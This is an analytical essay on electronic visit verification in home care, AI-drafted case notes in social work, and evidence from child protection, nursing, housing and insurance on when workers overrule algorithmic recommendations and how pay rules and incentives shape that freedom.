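Loose checks on working hours let an honest aide meet her client at church, but they also let a dishonest aide claim for hours she never worked, and a paper timesheet looks the same in both cases. MACPAC's *Electronic Visit Verification for Personal Care Services* (2019), by the body that advises Congress on Medicaid, explains why this worried the government. Medicaid spending on personal care rose from $10.9 billion in 2012 to $13.3 billion in 2015. In 2015 personal care accounted for 12% of the cases that state Medicaid fraud units investigated, and indictments had risen by 56% and convictions by 33% since 2012. Some federal investigations concerned patient harm or neglect as well as money.

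Some clients can't check on their aides themselves. One woman told Miller and colleagues about a 90-year-old neighbour with Alzheimer's disease who couldn't remember whether his aide had been, and whose daughter found EVV reassuring. The logs can also protect honest aides. An officer at an English council that monitors home care visits electronically said they helped to settle complaints that a worker hadn't turned up. A client in Ohio said neither clients nor workers objected to clocking in and out. She objected to GPS, which the law didn't require and which she thought did nothing to stop fraud.

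The figures show that fraud was a problem, but not that EVV reduces it. Indictments can rise because investigators look harder. Before most states had a system, the Congressional Budget Office projected that EVV would save $290 million over ten years. That is $29 million a year, or about 0.2% of what Medicaid spent on personal care in 2015. In their preprint *Electronic Visit Verification as a Fraud Surveillance Instrument*, Wachira and Kiriama (2026) look for anomalies in individual home care visits in Massachusetts. Anyone who uses the data this way has to separate fraud from dropped calls, and all 20 people Miller and colleagues interviewed had run into technical or operational problems.

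Even a perfect log shows only that the aide was in the home. A quality officer in England said that staff can prove when they arrived and left, but "can't prove what they did in between". An aide can pass the check after sitting in the kitchen for half an hour, and may fail it despite giving excellent care if the phone line is bad.

### Paying by the minute

British councils show how much depends on what the payer does with the log. Moore and Hayes (2018), in *The Electronic Monitoring of Care Work*, studied two neighbouring councils in south-west England that bought home care from private agencies and required them to use electronic monitoring. Their interviews in 2014 and 2015 included 14 home care workers. One council paid for the logged time in blocks of a quarter of an hour, and the other was moving to payment by the minute. Agencies passed these rules on to their staff. For a worker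 on £8 an hour with a 30-minute visit, they work out as follows:

| Minutes logged | Pay for the scheduled visit | Pay to the nearest quarter-hour | Pay by the minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | £4.00 | £2.00 | £2.00 |
| 22 | £4.00 | £2.00 | £2.93 |
| 23 | £4.00 | £4.00 | £3.07 |
| 30 | £4.00 | £4.00 | £4.00 |

If the agency pays for the scheduled visit, a worker can leave early on full pay, and the client may miss half her care. Under the quarter-hour rule, the twenty-third minute doubles the worker's pay, so she has a reason to stay until then whether or not the client needs her. Payment by the minute removes that jump, but she loses pay for every minute she leaves early. One worker had a client who sometimes wanted only tea and toast, which took 15 minutes. Her judgement that the client had what she needed was probably right, but she used to stay for the full half hour because leaving would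 have halved her pay.

Workers could lose pay when visits overran. One said she stayed on when a client had a fall or felt unwell, sometimes for an extra hour, and wasn't paid for it because the council wouldn't pay the agency. A manager told staff who wanted to chat with a client to log out first and do it in their own time. This directly affects care, because a lonely client may value conversation more than any other part of the visit. Workers also lost pay between visits. One was on call in uniform for seven hours, made six visits and was paid for three and a quarter hours.

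The council that paid in quarter-hours reported saving 10% of its budget for buying adult social care. Some of the savings from monitoring are hard to object to. An officer at the other council said it had been paying for visits that clients had cancelled because a daughter was there. But under these contracts the agency, and then the worker, bears the cost whenever plans change, including when a client is admitted to hospital.

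Other councils used the same kind of technology differently. Moore and Hayes also looked at seven councils that had adopted an ethical care charter drawn up by the trade union Unison. Only one paid agencies by the minute, and one of its agencies made up the difference so that staff didn't lose pay. Moore and Hayes also cite an earlier survey of home care workers employed directly by a council. Monitoring made their work more intense but didn't reduce their extra effort, and at that point it had not changed their hours or income. These are small and selected cases, but they suggest that payment rules do more harm to care than the log itself.

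New Zealand may be moving towards the British model. For *Experiences of Digital Technology for Home Support Workers* (2022), Salter, Vonk and Fromm interviewed 16 support workers, several of whom said that agencies wanted to dock their pay if they left a client 15 minutes early. One worker had to log in to her app four times for a single client. Others said that logging in delayed urgent care, and that if they forgot to do it, they couldn't correct the record themselves and had to explain to the office in unpaid time. GPS sometimes failed to find the client's house, especially in rural areas. Most of the workers were recruited through a trade union's Facebook group, and Fromm works for the union, so dissatisfied workers were probably overrepresented. The interviewees' complaints still closely match those of the American aides, although the two countries fund and organise home care differently.

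### Workers who keep their own records

An aide who disputes her pay often has no record of her hours except the one she is disputing. A worker on a union bargaining committee told Miller and colleagues that she couldn't call the electronic visit verification (EVV) system to check when she had clocked in or how many hours she had worked. Some researchers have therefore tried giving workers monitoring software of their own.

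For *Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Healthcare Work*, Ming, Tolera and colleagues (2025) adapted WeClock, an open-source app, for home care workers in New York State. The app tracks a worker's location, movement and use of work apps in the background and prompts her to note how her day went. The data stays on her phone unless she decides to share it. The study included 11 workers and 15 advocates, who campaign for better conditions.

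The workers found it useful to reflect on their own conditions. They were more willing than the advocates expected to show their data to employers, and more careful about what it might reveal about their clients. Workers wanted the app to benefit them soon in return for the effort of keeping the record, while advocates wanted data from many workers over a long period to use in campaigns. The data mostly confirmed what the advocates already knew about working conditions, and they doubted that numbers alone would persuade anyone. The study does not show that such records win pay disputes, but the Arkansas aide with the missing $900 could have used a dated log of her own to challenge the state's.

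### Notes that software drafts

EVV records when a visit starts and ends, while note-drafting software uses what people say during it. A worker records a conversation on her phone, and a speech recognition program transcribes it. A language model then drafts a summary, a case note or an assessment for her to check, edit and approve. Magic Notes, which the company Beam sells to British councils, can also recommend follow-up actions and draft letters.

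Nearly all the evidence on these tools comes from social workers employed by councils, not from home care aides. CARE, a British charity, cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute that found 85 local authorities use AI transcription in social care. *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* summarises a survey of 155 social workers by Social Work England, the profession's regulator, in which 40% had used AI at their employer's direction. The Moritz Center for Societal Impact (2026) surveyed 1,179 American social workers and found that 63.5% used AI in their current job, though that figure covers AI of any kind.

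Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, compares Magic Notes to "a Dictaphone and a typist" in CELCIS's webinar transcript *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* The comparison fits the transcript that Magic Notes produces but not the summary, because summarising involves choosing what to leave out, which a typist doesn't do.

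For example, an aide might ask a client whether she has had lunch. The client says yes, but the aide then sees an untouched sandwich by the sink. If the aide writes the note herself, she will probably start with the sandwich. A program that has only the audio of the visit will write that the client had eaten lunch. The aide can correct this, but she has to notice what is missing from a fluent paragraph that accurately reflects what the client said. If she doesn't, the next aide reads that the client is eating well, and any software that uses the notes to suggest which visits to drop relies on the same information.

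For *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice*, a literature review for Social Work England, Haider, Ferguson and colleagues (2025) consulted seven social workers and a project manager with experience of AI tools. The participants' main concern was that AI can't detect "something not said", such as body language and context. They also felt less able to use their professional curiosity while the AI was running. Haider and colleagues argue that writing is part of social work practice, not a separate task that follows it. A social worker is still working out what she thinks of a family's situation as she decides how to describe it, and a ready-made draft replaces some of that thinking.

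An AI draft can also bias a social worker's judgement. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* reports that AI summaries of case notes used words like "disabled" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women. The summaries were more likely to leave out similar needs in women or describe them in milder terms. A social worker who reads one woman's summary may find nothing wrong with it, since the pattern appears only when someone compares many. LSE adds that it is unclear which models councils use, so the finding may not apply to all their tools.

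Invented details are easier to catch, at least for someone who was in the room. CARE reports that some official records have contained false warnings of suicidal thoughts. The social worker who held the conversation should know that nobody mentioned suicide, but a colleague who reads the file a year later has no way to tell that the warning is false.

The wording of records matters to the people they describe. Morgan points out that adults who grew up in care come back to read their files, and believes that these now give them a fuller account of their early years. Rothera and Macdonald (2025) spoke to social workers, employers and educators in England for *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, and heard a contrary worry, that AI changes people's voices in the record. Both may be right, because a fuller record can still fail to sound like the child.

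### Time saved and time spent checking

The largest figures for time saved come from councils and from Beam. Haider and colleagues report that pilots of Magic Notes cut the time for follow-up case notes from four hours to one and a half, and saved social workers an average of 12 hours a week on administration. Beam extrapolates this to about £2 billion a year across the United Kingdom, assuming that all social workers would save as much time as those in the pilots. A pilot in Dumfries and Galloway's adult protection team saved up to nine hours a week. The council then trained 1,100 staff but didn't require them to use the tool, and about 300 use it regularly. If the people who gained most are the ones who kept using it, their savings are a poor guide to what the other 800 would save.

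Reported time savings varied more widely in independent interviews. Researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute carried out 39 interviews across 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a British organisation that advises on social care. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that some social workers had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Most said the tools saved them time, and many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes.

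Not all the time that recording software saves goes to clients. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), written for England's Department for Education, cites a survey in which social workers worked 45 hours a week, spending 29 on a computer or paperwork and 11 with families. It warns that assumptions about where saved hours go need closer examination. Some of Bruff's interviewees used theirs to go home on time for the first time in years, which is a gain but doesn't give clients more care. One used hers to ask children how their day at school had been. Morgan promised staff in Dumfries and Galloway that the time would go into better relationships, but knew that some other areas had seen it as a chance to give social workers more cases.

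It is much less clear how carefully people check the drafts. Staff at Dumfries and Galloway must edit every note, though they can meet that rule by correcting a date, and line managers carry out an extra quality check. Rothera and Macdonald found that some English employers promote AI and give guidance, some allow it without guidance, and others ban it from work with the public. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, which quotes the Ada Lovelace study, says that social workers' views of the tools' accuracy, and of what a "human in the loop" means, "vary significantly". Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the study called current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch". Interviews can show that people disagree about checking, but they can't show how many errors people miss.

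Social workers might check draft notes only superficially because a full check uses up some of the time the software saves. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute and read at roughly 240, so an hour's conversation produces a transcript of about 9,000 words, which takes nearly 40 minutes to read. A social worker who saves two and a half hours on her notes could check the draft against the whole transcript and still keep three quarters of that time. If she checks it against her memory instead, she keeps nearly all of the time, but she is less likely to notice what the draft left out.

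Checking an AI-drafted visit note against the transcript probably takes a home care aide longer than writing the note herself. If she and her client talk for half of a 30-minute visit, the transcript runs to about 2,250 words and takes nine minutes to read. An aide with another client waiting is therefore likely to approve the draft from memory. Before buying such a tool, an agency could test how well aides do this by giving them drafts of notes on their recent visits, with a few planted mistakes and omissions, and counting how many they correct.

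## Whether workers overrule recommendations, and with what results

Aides overrule software when they dismiss an alert or even just correct a drafted note, and coordinators do so when they change a suggested match. Software suppliers and home care agencies could count these cases, but platforms rarely publish such figures. The best measurements come from American child protection agencies, where researchers have compared risk scores with what staff decided and what later happened to the children. Other evidence comes from experiments with nurses, interviews in homeless services, and disputes over insurance and public care programmes.

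Some of these findings carry over to care platforms, because an aide who gets an alert about a client is in much the same position as a child protection worker. Both decide quickly with incomplete information, and both often know something about the client or family that isn't in the software's data. But child protection workers sit beside colleagues and can open the records behind a score, while an aide is usually alone and sees only what the app shows her. The studies also reveal little about matching, because an aide has no recommendation to overrule if the app ranks her fifth for a client and offers the visit to someone else.

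The child protection tools are also fairly simple statistical models that rely mainly on old case records. A more accurate system would leave workers fewer mistakes to catch, so if they kept overruling it as often, more of their overrides would be wrong.

### Overruling and being right

How often a worker overrules a system shows little about the quality of her judgement. In an invented example, software advises aides after each of 100 visits whether to call a nurse, and its advice is wrong 20 times. An aide who always follows the advice makes 20 wrong decisions. An aide who overrules it ten times makes ten wrong decisions if the advice was wrong every time she overruled it, and 30 if it was right every time. Her override rate is the same in both cases, so a company that published only that rate would hide the difference.

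Researchers therefore need a way to identify which recommendations were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used an unusual one, a software fault that had shown a county's staff the wrong scores for more than a year.

Researchers distinguish two ways in which people misuse recommendations. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a recommendation despite available information that it is wrong. It can cause an error of omission, as when an aide does nothing about a drowsy client because no alert has come, or an error of commission, as when she acts on a false alarm without looking at the client. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes, even when its advice is good. Earlier research links automation bias to complex tasks and time pressure, both of which are common in home care.

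### A county that showed the wrong scores

The fault occurred in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County staff have used since August 2016 to score reports of child maltreatment. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate some reports, such as those of sexual abuse. Most of the others allege neglect, and the county can choose whether to investigate these (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The screener takes the call, looks up the family's records and then sees a score from 1 to 20. The first version of the tool also labelled a report "mandatory" if it scored 18 or more for the risk that the child would be removed from home. Staff could dismiss such a report only with a supervisor's approval.

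Faulty database queries returned zeros for parts of some families' histories, so the score on the screen was not always the one that the model should have produced. Most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared both versions with what staff had decided about 11,802 reports:

| Reports | Share that staff sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Labelled "mandatory" on the screen | 66% |
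| Labelled "mandatory" only because of the fault | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 when the correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Shown any other score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

Staff did overrule the tool, dismissing about a third of the reports with the mandatory label and 43% of those wrongly given that label. They were better at catching missing warnings than false alarms. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, they investigated the highest-risk families about as often as when the label was correct. When the score was too high, they clearly corrected for it only in the top band.

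More than half of the families with a false mandatory label were still investigated. Automation bias may not explain all of these cases, since many of the errors were small and some families will have needed a visit for reasons unrelated to the score.

The corrected score is an imperfect measure of whether screeners were right, because it only shows what the model would have predicted with the proper data. Another check is whether investigators, after visiting the home, also thought the family needed help. Among families that screeners sent for investigation after seeing a score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

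De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons for this success. Screeners could still open the county's records, which held the correct history, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. An aide lacks the first advantage if her app shows an alert without the readings behind it, and the second if she has never done the job without the app.

### What the screeners knew

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours in the Allegheny office, watching and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They describe how staff could recognise a bad score. Staff overruled one score that seemed high mainly because the records included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another case the score was low, but staff sent an investigator because the caller described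 a worrying relative who was visiting the child. Screeners also discounted high scores they attributed to separated parents repeatedly reporting each other.

The screeners knew much less about the tool itself. The county had deliberately told them little about the model because it feared they would change what they entered to get the score they wanted. They tried to work out how it scored reports by betting on scores in advance, or by running the same report with and without a particular relative. Some of their conclusions were correct, such as that a history of repeated reports raised the score. But several believed that including more people in a report also raised it, when the model gave a negative weight to the number of children. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information. A screener who overrules a score because of a false belief about the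 model may still make the right decision, but partly by luck.

The override rate also understates how often staff disagreed with the tool, because they limited their overrides to stay within a "budget" of disagreements. Some told Kawakami and colleagues that they had accepted a high score against their own judgement, and each override required a written explanation. Part of the 66% in the table may therefore be reluctant agreement.

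Experience also matters, though it is not clear how much. Four of the nine call screeners had never done the job without the tool, so they lacked the earlier practice that De-Arteaga and colleagues thought had protected families from the faulty scores. Another study of the hotline, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), found that senior screeners persistently sent reports for investigation at higher rates, so whether a family got a visit depended partly on who took the call.

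### Black and white families

Investigations are intrusive, and American agencies investigate Black families much more often than white ones. Researchers have therefore asked whether screeners who overrule the tool widen this gap or narrow it. A research team that included Cheng and Stapleton first reported in 2022 that screeners narrowed it. The county then sent the team better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, recalculated the results. They compared what staff did with what would have happened if the county had simply investigated every report with a high score:

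| | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Tool alone (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black children investigated | 50.5% | 50.2% | 67.9% |
| White children investigated | 42.7% | 43.1% | 50.0% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |

The racial gap when screeners used the tool was much smaller than the tool alone would have produced, but only slightly smaller than before the county had a tool. On these figures, the screeners mainly kept the tool from widening the gap.

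The new data also reversed the finding that the tool alone was more accurate than staff using it. In the first analysis, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, and staff using it were right for 46.5%. In the second, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that the data can't settle which is more accurate. They also object to the comparison because it measures how well screeners predicted later reports and removals, when the screeners were trying to decide whether a child was safe at the time.

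Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, give the tool more credit for reducing racial disparities. They compared reports from before and after its introduction, using data from 2010 to 2020, and estimated that it cut the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11. They also estimated that it cut the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. Two of the three authors helped develop the tool, which is a reason for some caution. However, their paper compares actual decisions made before and after the tool was introduced, while Stapleton and colleagues' analysis includes a tool-only policy that was never used.

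Most of that reduction came from high-risk reports, which the tool sends for investigation unless a supervisor intervenes. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that racial gaps varied less between screeners after the tool arrived. So at least some of the improvement came from staff following the tool. The two studies are compatible, because staff and the tool can each correct some of the other's errors. A company that wanted both benefits would have to leave workers free to disagree with the tool and give them a reason to take its advice seriously.

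### A trial in Colorado

None of these studies can show directly whether children were safer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child, but only for families chosen at random. Grimon and Mills then linked the 4,681 children in the trial to statewide hospital records, which neither the teams nor the software had seen.

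The conditions were close to what defenders of the assistive principle have in mind. Social workers could choose whether to consult the score, and nobody penalised them for ignoring it. They knew it was based on the family's history with child protection and didn't include the new allegation. Their training included cases in which the score would mislead, such as a child with no history but a clear report of sexual abuse. They looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

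Children whose teams could see the score went on to have fewer hospital admissions for injury, about 13 per 100 children compared with 17. This 21% reduction falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index of six signs of possible maltreatment, including injuries, self-harm and exposure to drugs, was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (p = 0.046). The difference was largest among the worst-off children. About 0.6% of the children whose teams could see the score were in the top 1% of harm across the whole trial, compared with about 1.5% of the children whose teams had no score.

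The teams achieved this without following the scores. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without the software, and with it they were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. Among children with the same score, they chose different ones to investigate. When teams could see the score, their meeting notes more often covered who had custody, siblings, and what had changed since the last report. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a long family history, so they could concentrate on whether the new report fitted it. Nearly all of the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss.

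The trial also offers evidence on whether workers were right to disagree with the software. Dismissing a report about a child with a score of 20 goes about as far against its prediction as a team can. When teams without the software dismissed such reports, the children went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. When teams had seen the score and still dismissed the report, the figure was about 0.1. The groups were small, and this difference too falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07), but it suggests that workers who depart from a score they have seen make better decisions than workers who never saw it.

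Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the software had made every decision by picking the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the software, the children would have fared no better than they did with teams who could see the score. The software alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families.

The results are a limited guide to home care. The trial took place in one largely white county, and hospital visits are only a rough measure of maltreatment. The researchers found no clear change in how often people reported the same children again or in how many children were removed from home. They also can't rule out that any prompt to look at a family's history would have worked as well as the score. The biggest difference from home care is that the teams had colleagues to argue with and could spend a quarter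 of an hour on a hard case, which an aide on a short visit can't do.

### Nurses with right and wrong predictions

Researchers can also deliberately give wrong advice when no real patient depends on it. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested three AI aids that help nurses recognise when a patient is heading for an emergency. The aids combined recommendations and explanations in different ways. Participants monitored patients remotely and judged how likely each was to need urgent care.

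In an experiment summarised by the American Organization for Nursing Leadership in *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses did 50% to 60% better when the AI's prediction was more accurate, but their performance fell steeply when it was wrong. The experiment did not count overrides, but the steep fall suggests that participants did not routinely recognise and reject bad predictions.

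This result is much less encouraging than Allegheny's, and the participants may explain part of the difference. Nearly all were students, while Allegheny's screeners had records, callers and colleagues to consult. A new home care aide who gets a prediction on her phone may have more in common with the students, but she can look at the client, which someone watching a remote monitor can't do.

The experiment also shows why a product's average performance can mislead a buyer. An agency that tried an infection alert for a month would mostly see mornings when the alert was right and aides did better with it. It might never see a morning when the alert was wrong and the aide trusted it. In Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, Morey says that no algorithm can be perfect, so the people and the AI together have to cope when it performs poorly. His team recommends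 testing them together, including on cases the AI gets wrong.

Nurses may also trust AI too little. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that nurses are increasingly wary of hospital AI, and a senior manager at a New York cancer centre blames faulty algorithms and poor implementation for stalled projects. Wariness is good judgement when a tool is poor, but nurses who ignore a good tool miss the improvement that accurate predictions gave the participants in the experiment.

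### Scores for housing

Workers in the Colorado trial who disagreed with the score made a different decision themselves, but workers in homeless services may have to ask for a different decision. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied an American county that had housing for fewer than half of the people who needed it. When a worker presses a button, software uses the county's records to estimate how likely a person is to visit an emergency room more than four times, enter a mental health hospital or go to jail over the next year if she stays homeless. The software converts the result into a score from 1 to 10, which determines her place on the waiting lists.

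The researchers showed the system to 21 people in comic strips that each explained one design choice. Four were county workers who used it, five worked for charities and other service providers, and 12 were or had been homeless. Workers described people whose needs the records missed. One man had a diagnosis of schizophrenia and had lived in abandoned buildings for two years, but he scored only three. Another worker said that someone who used to visit the emergency room every week might stop because he had moved into a tent, and his health might be worse. His records would then show fewer visits, and the software could give him a lower score.

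A worker who thinks a score is wrong can run an older questionnaire that produces its own score, or file a request for priority. The workers said the county discouraged both. One described having to give someone a score that qualified them for nothing, and said "we're both helpless in that situation". The worker who helped the man with schizophrenia filed a request for him, but said getting him services took a great deal of work.

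In these accounts, workers disagree with the scores but find it hard to act on their disagreement. It is unclear how often the workers are right, since nobody followed up the people they wanted to move up the list. The county has a reasonable case for limiting overrides. Because housing is so scarce, moving one person up the list moves others down, and priority requests favour people who happen to know a determined worker. The questionnaire can also favour people who are good at tests, which is how one formerly homeless man explained his own place.

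A fairer rule would let workers challenge scores if they gave reasons, and would require checks on the results for everyone on the list. If workers regularly raised the scores of people who had stopped using hospitals, the county would learn that its software counts the end of hospital visits as a good sign when it is sometimes a bad one. At present that knowledge stays with the workers. Several participants said the county had invited comments on its earlier questionnaire but stopped asking once it adopted the software.

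### When advice becomes a rule

Some systems give workers no way to overrule them. Until 2016, nurses who assessed people for Medicaid home care in Arkansas used their own judgement to set each person's weekly hours. The state then introduced an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment, and each group had a fixed number of hours. Nurses still visited people at home to ask the questions, but they no longer set the hours. The Verge reported in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32.

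Arkansas defended the algorithm as more consistent than its nurses, who could give different hours to people with similar needs. This is a fair argument for standard rules, but the software also contained mistakes, including one in how it handled cerebral palsy, and the nurses had no power to correct the results. The mistakes came to light only after clients sued with the help of legal aid lawyers. In 2018 a state judge struck down the rule adopting the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice of it, and Arkansas later replaced the system. The ruling was procedural, so it did not establish that the nurses' allocations had been better.

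In Bovens and Zouridis's terms, Arkansas moved the decision from street-level to system-level bureaucracy in one step. The health insurer UnitedHealth left the decision with its staff, but reportedly gave them little room to use their own judgement. Its subsidiary naviHealth supplies a tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient with past patients to estimate how long she will need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth says the estimate is a guide and doesn't determine coverage. In 2023, however, reporters at the health news site STAT found that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the estimate, and later within 1%.

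A target like that turns advice into something close to a rule. Suppose a case manager has 20 patients, each with an estimated stay of 20 days. A margin of 1% on those 400 days allows her four extra days across all her patients. If she judges that one woman who lives alone needs another week before she can climb her stairs, she will miss the target, even if she is right, unless she sends other patients home early.

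Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023, claiming that more than nine in ten of the denials patients appealed were reversed. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to continue. Very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have the strongest cases, so the tool may have been wrong less often than the families' figure suggests, even if that figure is correct. Finding the true error rate would require checking what happened to the patients who went home on the predicted day without complaint.

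## What platform incentives do to the freedom to overrule

A worker can have the right to make a decision but face consequences that deter them from making it, as UnitedHealth's case managers reportedly did when they wanted longer stays for their patients.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how someone can have the right to make a decision without controlling it. In its model, a subordinate proposes a project and his boss may overrule him. Either of them can make the effort to find out how good the possible projects are. If the boss has found out, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise she approves his proposal, because she would probably do worse by choosing blindly. He then has real authority, although she still has formal authority.

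A coordinator may have the final say over matches proposed by scheduling software but lack the time to check them all. Suppose, as an illustration, that the software proposes 100 matches a day and she has time to check 20. She finds the best aide for each of those 20, scoring one point per match. By her standards, the software's choices average 0.7 points. If she approves the other 80 unread, she scores 20 + 80 × 0.7 = 76 points, probably more than she could get by rejecting them and guessing. Approving them is sensible, but she has real authority over only the fifth of the matches that she checks.

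Aghion and Tirole call the 0.7 figure "congruence", meaning how well the subordinate's preferred choice also suits the boss. Scheduling software has no preferences, so congruence here depends on whether the people who set its weights want what the coordinator wants. If they care more about travel time than she does, the figure falls, and she may not notice because she isn't looking at those 80 matches. In their model, overload and urgency both move real authority to the subordinate, and a coordinator who has to replace a sick aide at seven in the morning faces both.

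The agency has formal authority through the care plan, but the aide has real authority inside the client's home because managers can't see the visit. A sensor that records what happened for managers can take some of that authority from the aide without any change in the rules.

Closer supervision also has a drawback for the boss, because a subordinate who is overruled more often has less reason to find anything out. An aide who knows that the office will believe the sensor whatever she reports has less reason to ask the client how she slept. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from cases where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement. In those cases, more checking makes people behave better. Checking that an aide turned up is close to the embezzlement case, but checking how she used a spare ten minutes is not, because nobody can fully specify the right use in advance.

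Subordinates may also tell a boss less when their goals differ from hers, because she could use the information to overrule them. The Norwegian staff who left extra care out of the record worked in the municipality with the strictest managers, and they behaved much as the model predicts.

In the basic model, a well-informed boss can overrule her subordinate without penalty, but an aide who overrules an app may lose pay, shifts or her manager's trust.

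### Advice that changes what people want

Economists usually treat advice as information, which a sensible person uses if it helps and ignores if it doesn't. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, add that a recommendation can also change what a person wants, because being wrong after rejecting it is worse for them than being wrong without it. Part of this added penalty is institutional, since a doctor who harms a patient after rejecting an algorithm's recommendation can expect harder questions than one who harms a patient by following it. Part may be psychological, since people tend to feel losses more than gains and may compare their result with what the recommended choice would have brought.

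Suppose an aide with a drowsy client has to decide whether to call a nurse. If a needless call does 1 unit of harm and a missed illness does 3, she should call whenever the chance of illness is above 1 in 4, which is 1 / (1 + 3). Now suppose the app advises a call, and she expects to suffer 4 more units herself if she ignores it and the client turns out to be ill. Her threshold drops to 1 / (1 + 3 + 4), or 1 in 8. If she thinks the chance is 1 in 5, having already taken the app's advice into account, she will call even though she believes the call isn't worth making.

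McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this extra penalty makes people follow recommendations more and never improves the decisions, as long as the worker and the designer want the same result. The decisions lose information that only the worker has. They also show that giving a recommendation can do more harm than giving none when the penalty is very high and the software has much less information than the worker. This might be true of an app with a week of readings and an aide who has visited the client for three years.

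Workers usually take a greater risk by rejecting cautious advice than by rejecting bold advice. Doctors, for example, are rarely sued for ordering an unnecessary test. Similarly, an aide can safely call a nurse when the app hasn't advised it, but she takes a risk if she ignores its advice to call.

This is a theory, and the evidence for it is indirect. McLaughlin and Spiess cite experiments in which people followed advice more closely when they saw it before forming their own view. That fits the model, but the advice may simply have anchored their thinking. McLaughlin and Spiess also accept that pressure to comply can improve decisions when a worker's own aims are worse than the designer's. Such pressure might well have improved the decisions of Boston's housing staff, who bent the rules for tenants they favoured.

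### When an aide would depart from the app

McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a flat cost that a person pays for any departure, whether or not she turns out to be wrong. If that cost is high enough, she will follow advice that she knows is mistaken. A simple illustrative model can combine the flat cost with the cost of being wrong. Suppose an aide disagrees with her app about a client, and one of them is right. Five numbers describe her position:

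- p is the chance that she is right.
- V is the weight she gives to the client getting the right care.
- F is the blame she expects if she follows the app and it is wrong.
- D is the blame she expects if she departs from the app and she is wrong.
- k is the penalty for departing at all, such as a lower rating, lost shifts or unpaid time spent explaining.

Departing is worth p × V − (1 − p) × D − k to her, and following is worth (1 − p) × V − p × F. She departs when the first is larger, that is, when p > (V + D + k) / (2V + D + F).

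| Her situation | V | F | D | k | How sure she must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, no penalty | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| More blame for departing | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 62.5% |
| The same, with a small penalty | 10 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 75% |
| The same, with a large penalty | 10 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 100% |
| Large penalty, but she cares twice as much | 20 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 81% |

In the first row, the care worker acts on her own view whenever she is more likely to be right than wrong, which is what her client would want. In the fourth row she never overrules the AI, although no rule forbids it. This happens whenever k is at least as large as V + F. The nursing assistant who went to work with COVID-19 rather than lose points on Clipboard was in roughly this position, since she was sure she should stay away from patients and went anyway.

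The harm in the third row is harder to see. Suppose the aide disagrees with the app 100 times, is 70% sure each time, and is right 70 times. With a threshold of 75%, she follows the app every time, so 30 clients get the right care instead of 70, and the company's log shows no overrides for these cases. In the cases where she does override the app, she is at least 75% sure, so most of her overrides turn out well. A manager who sees few overrides, most of them justified, could easily conclude that the software seldom goes wrong and that staff correct it when it does.

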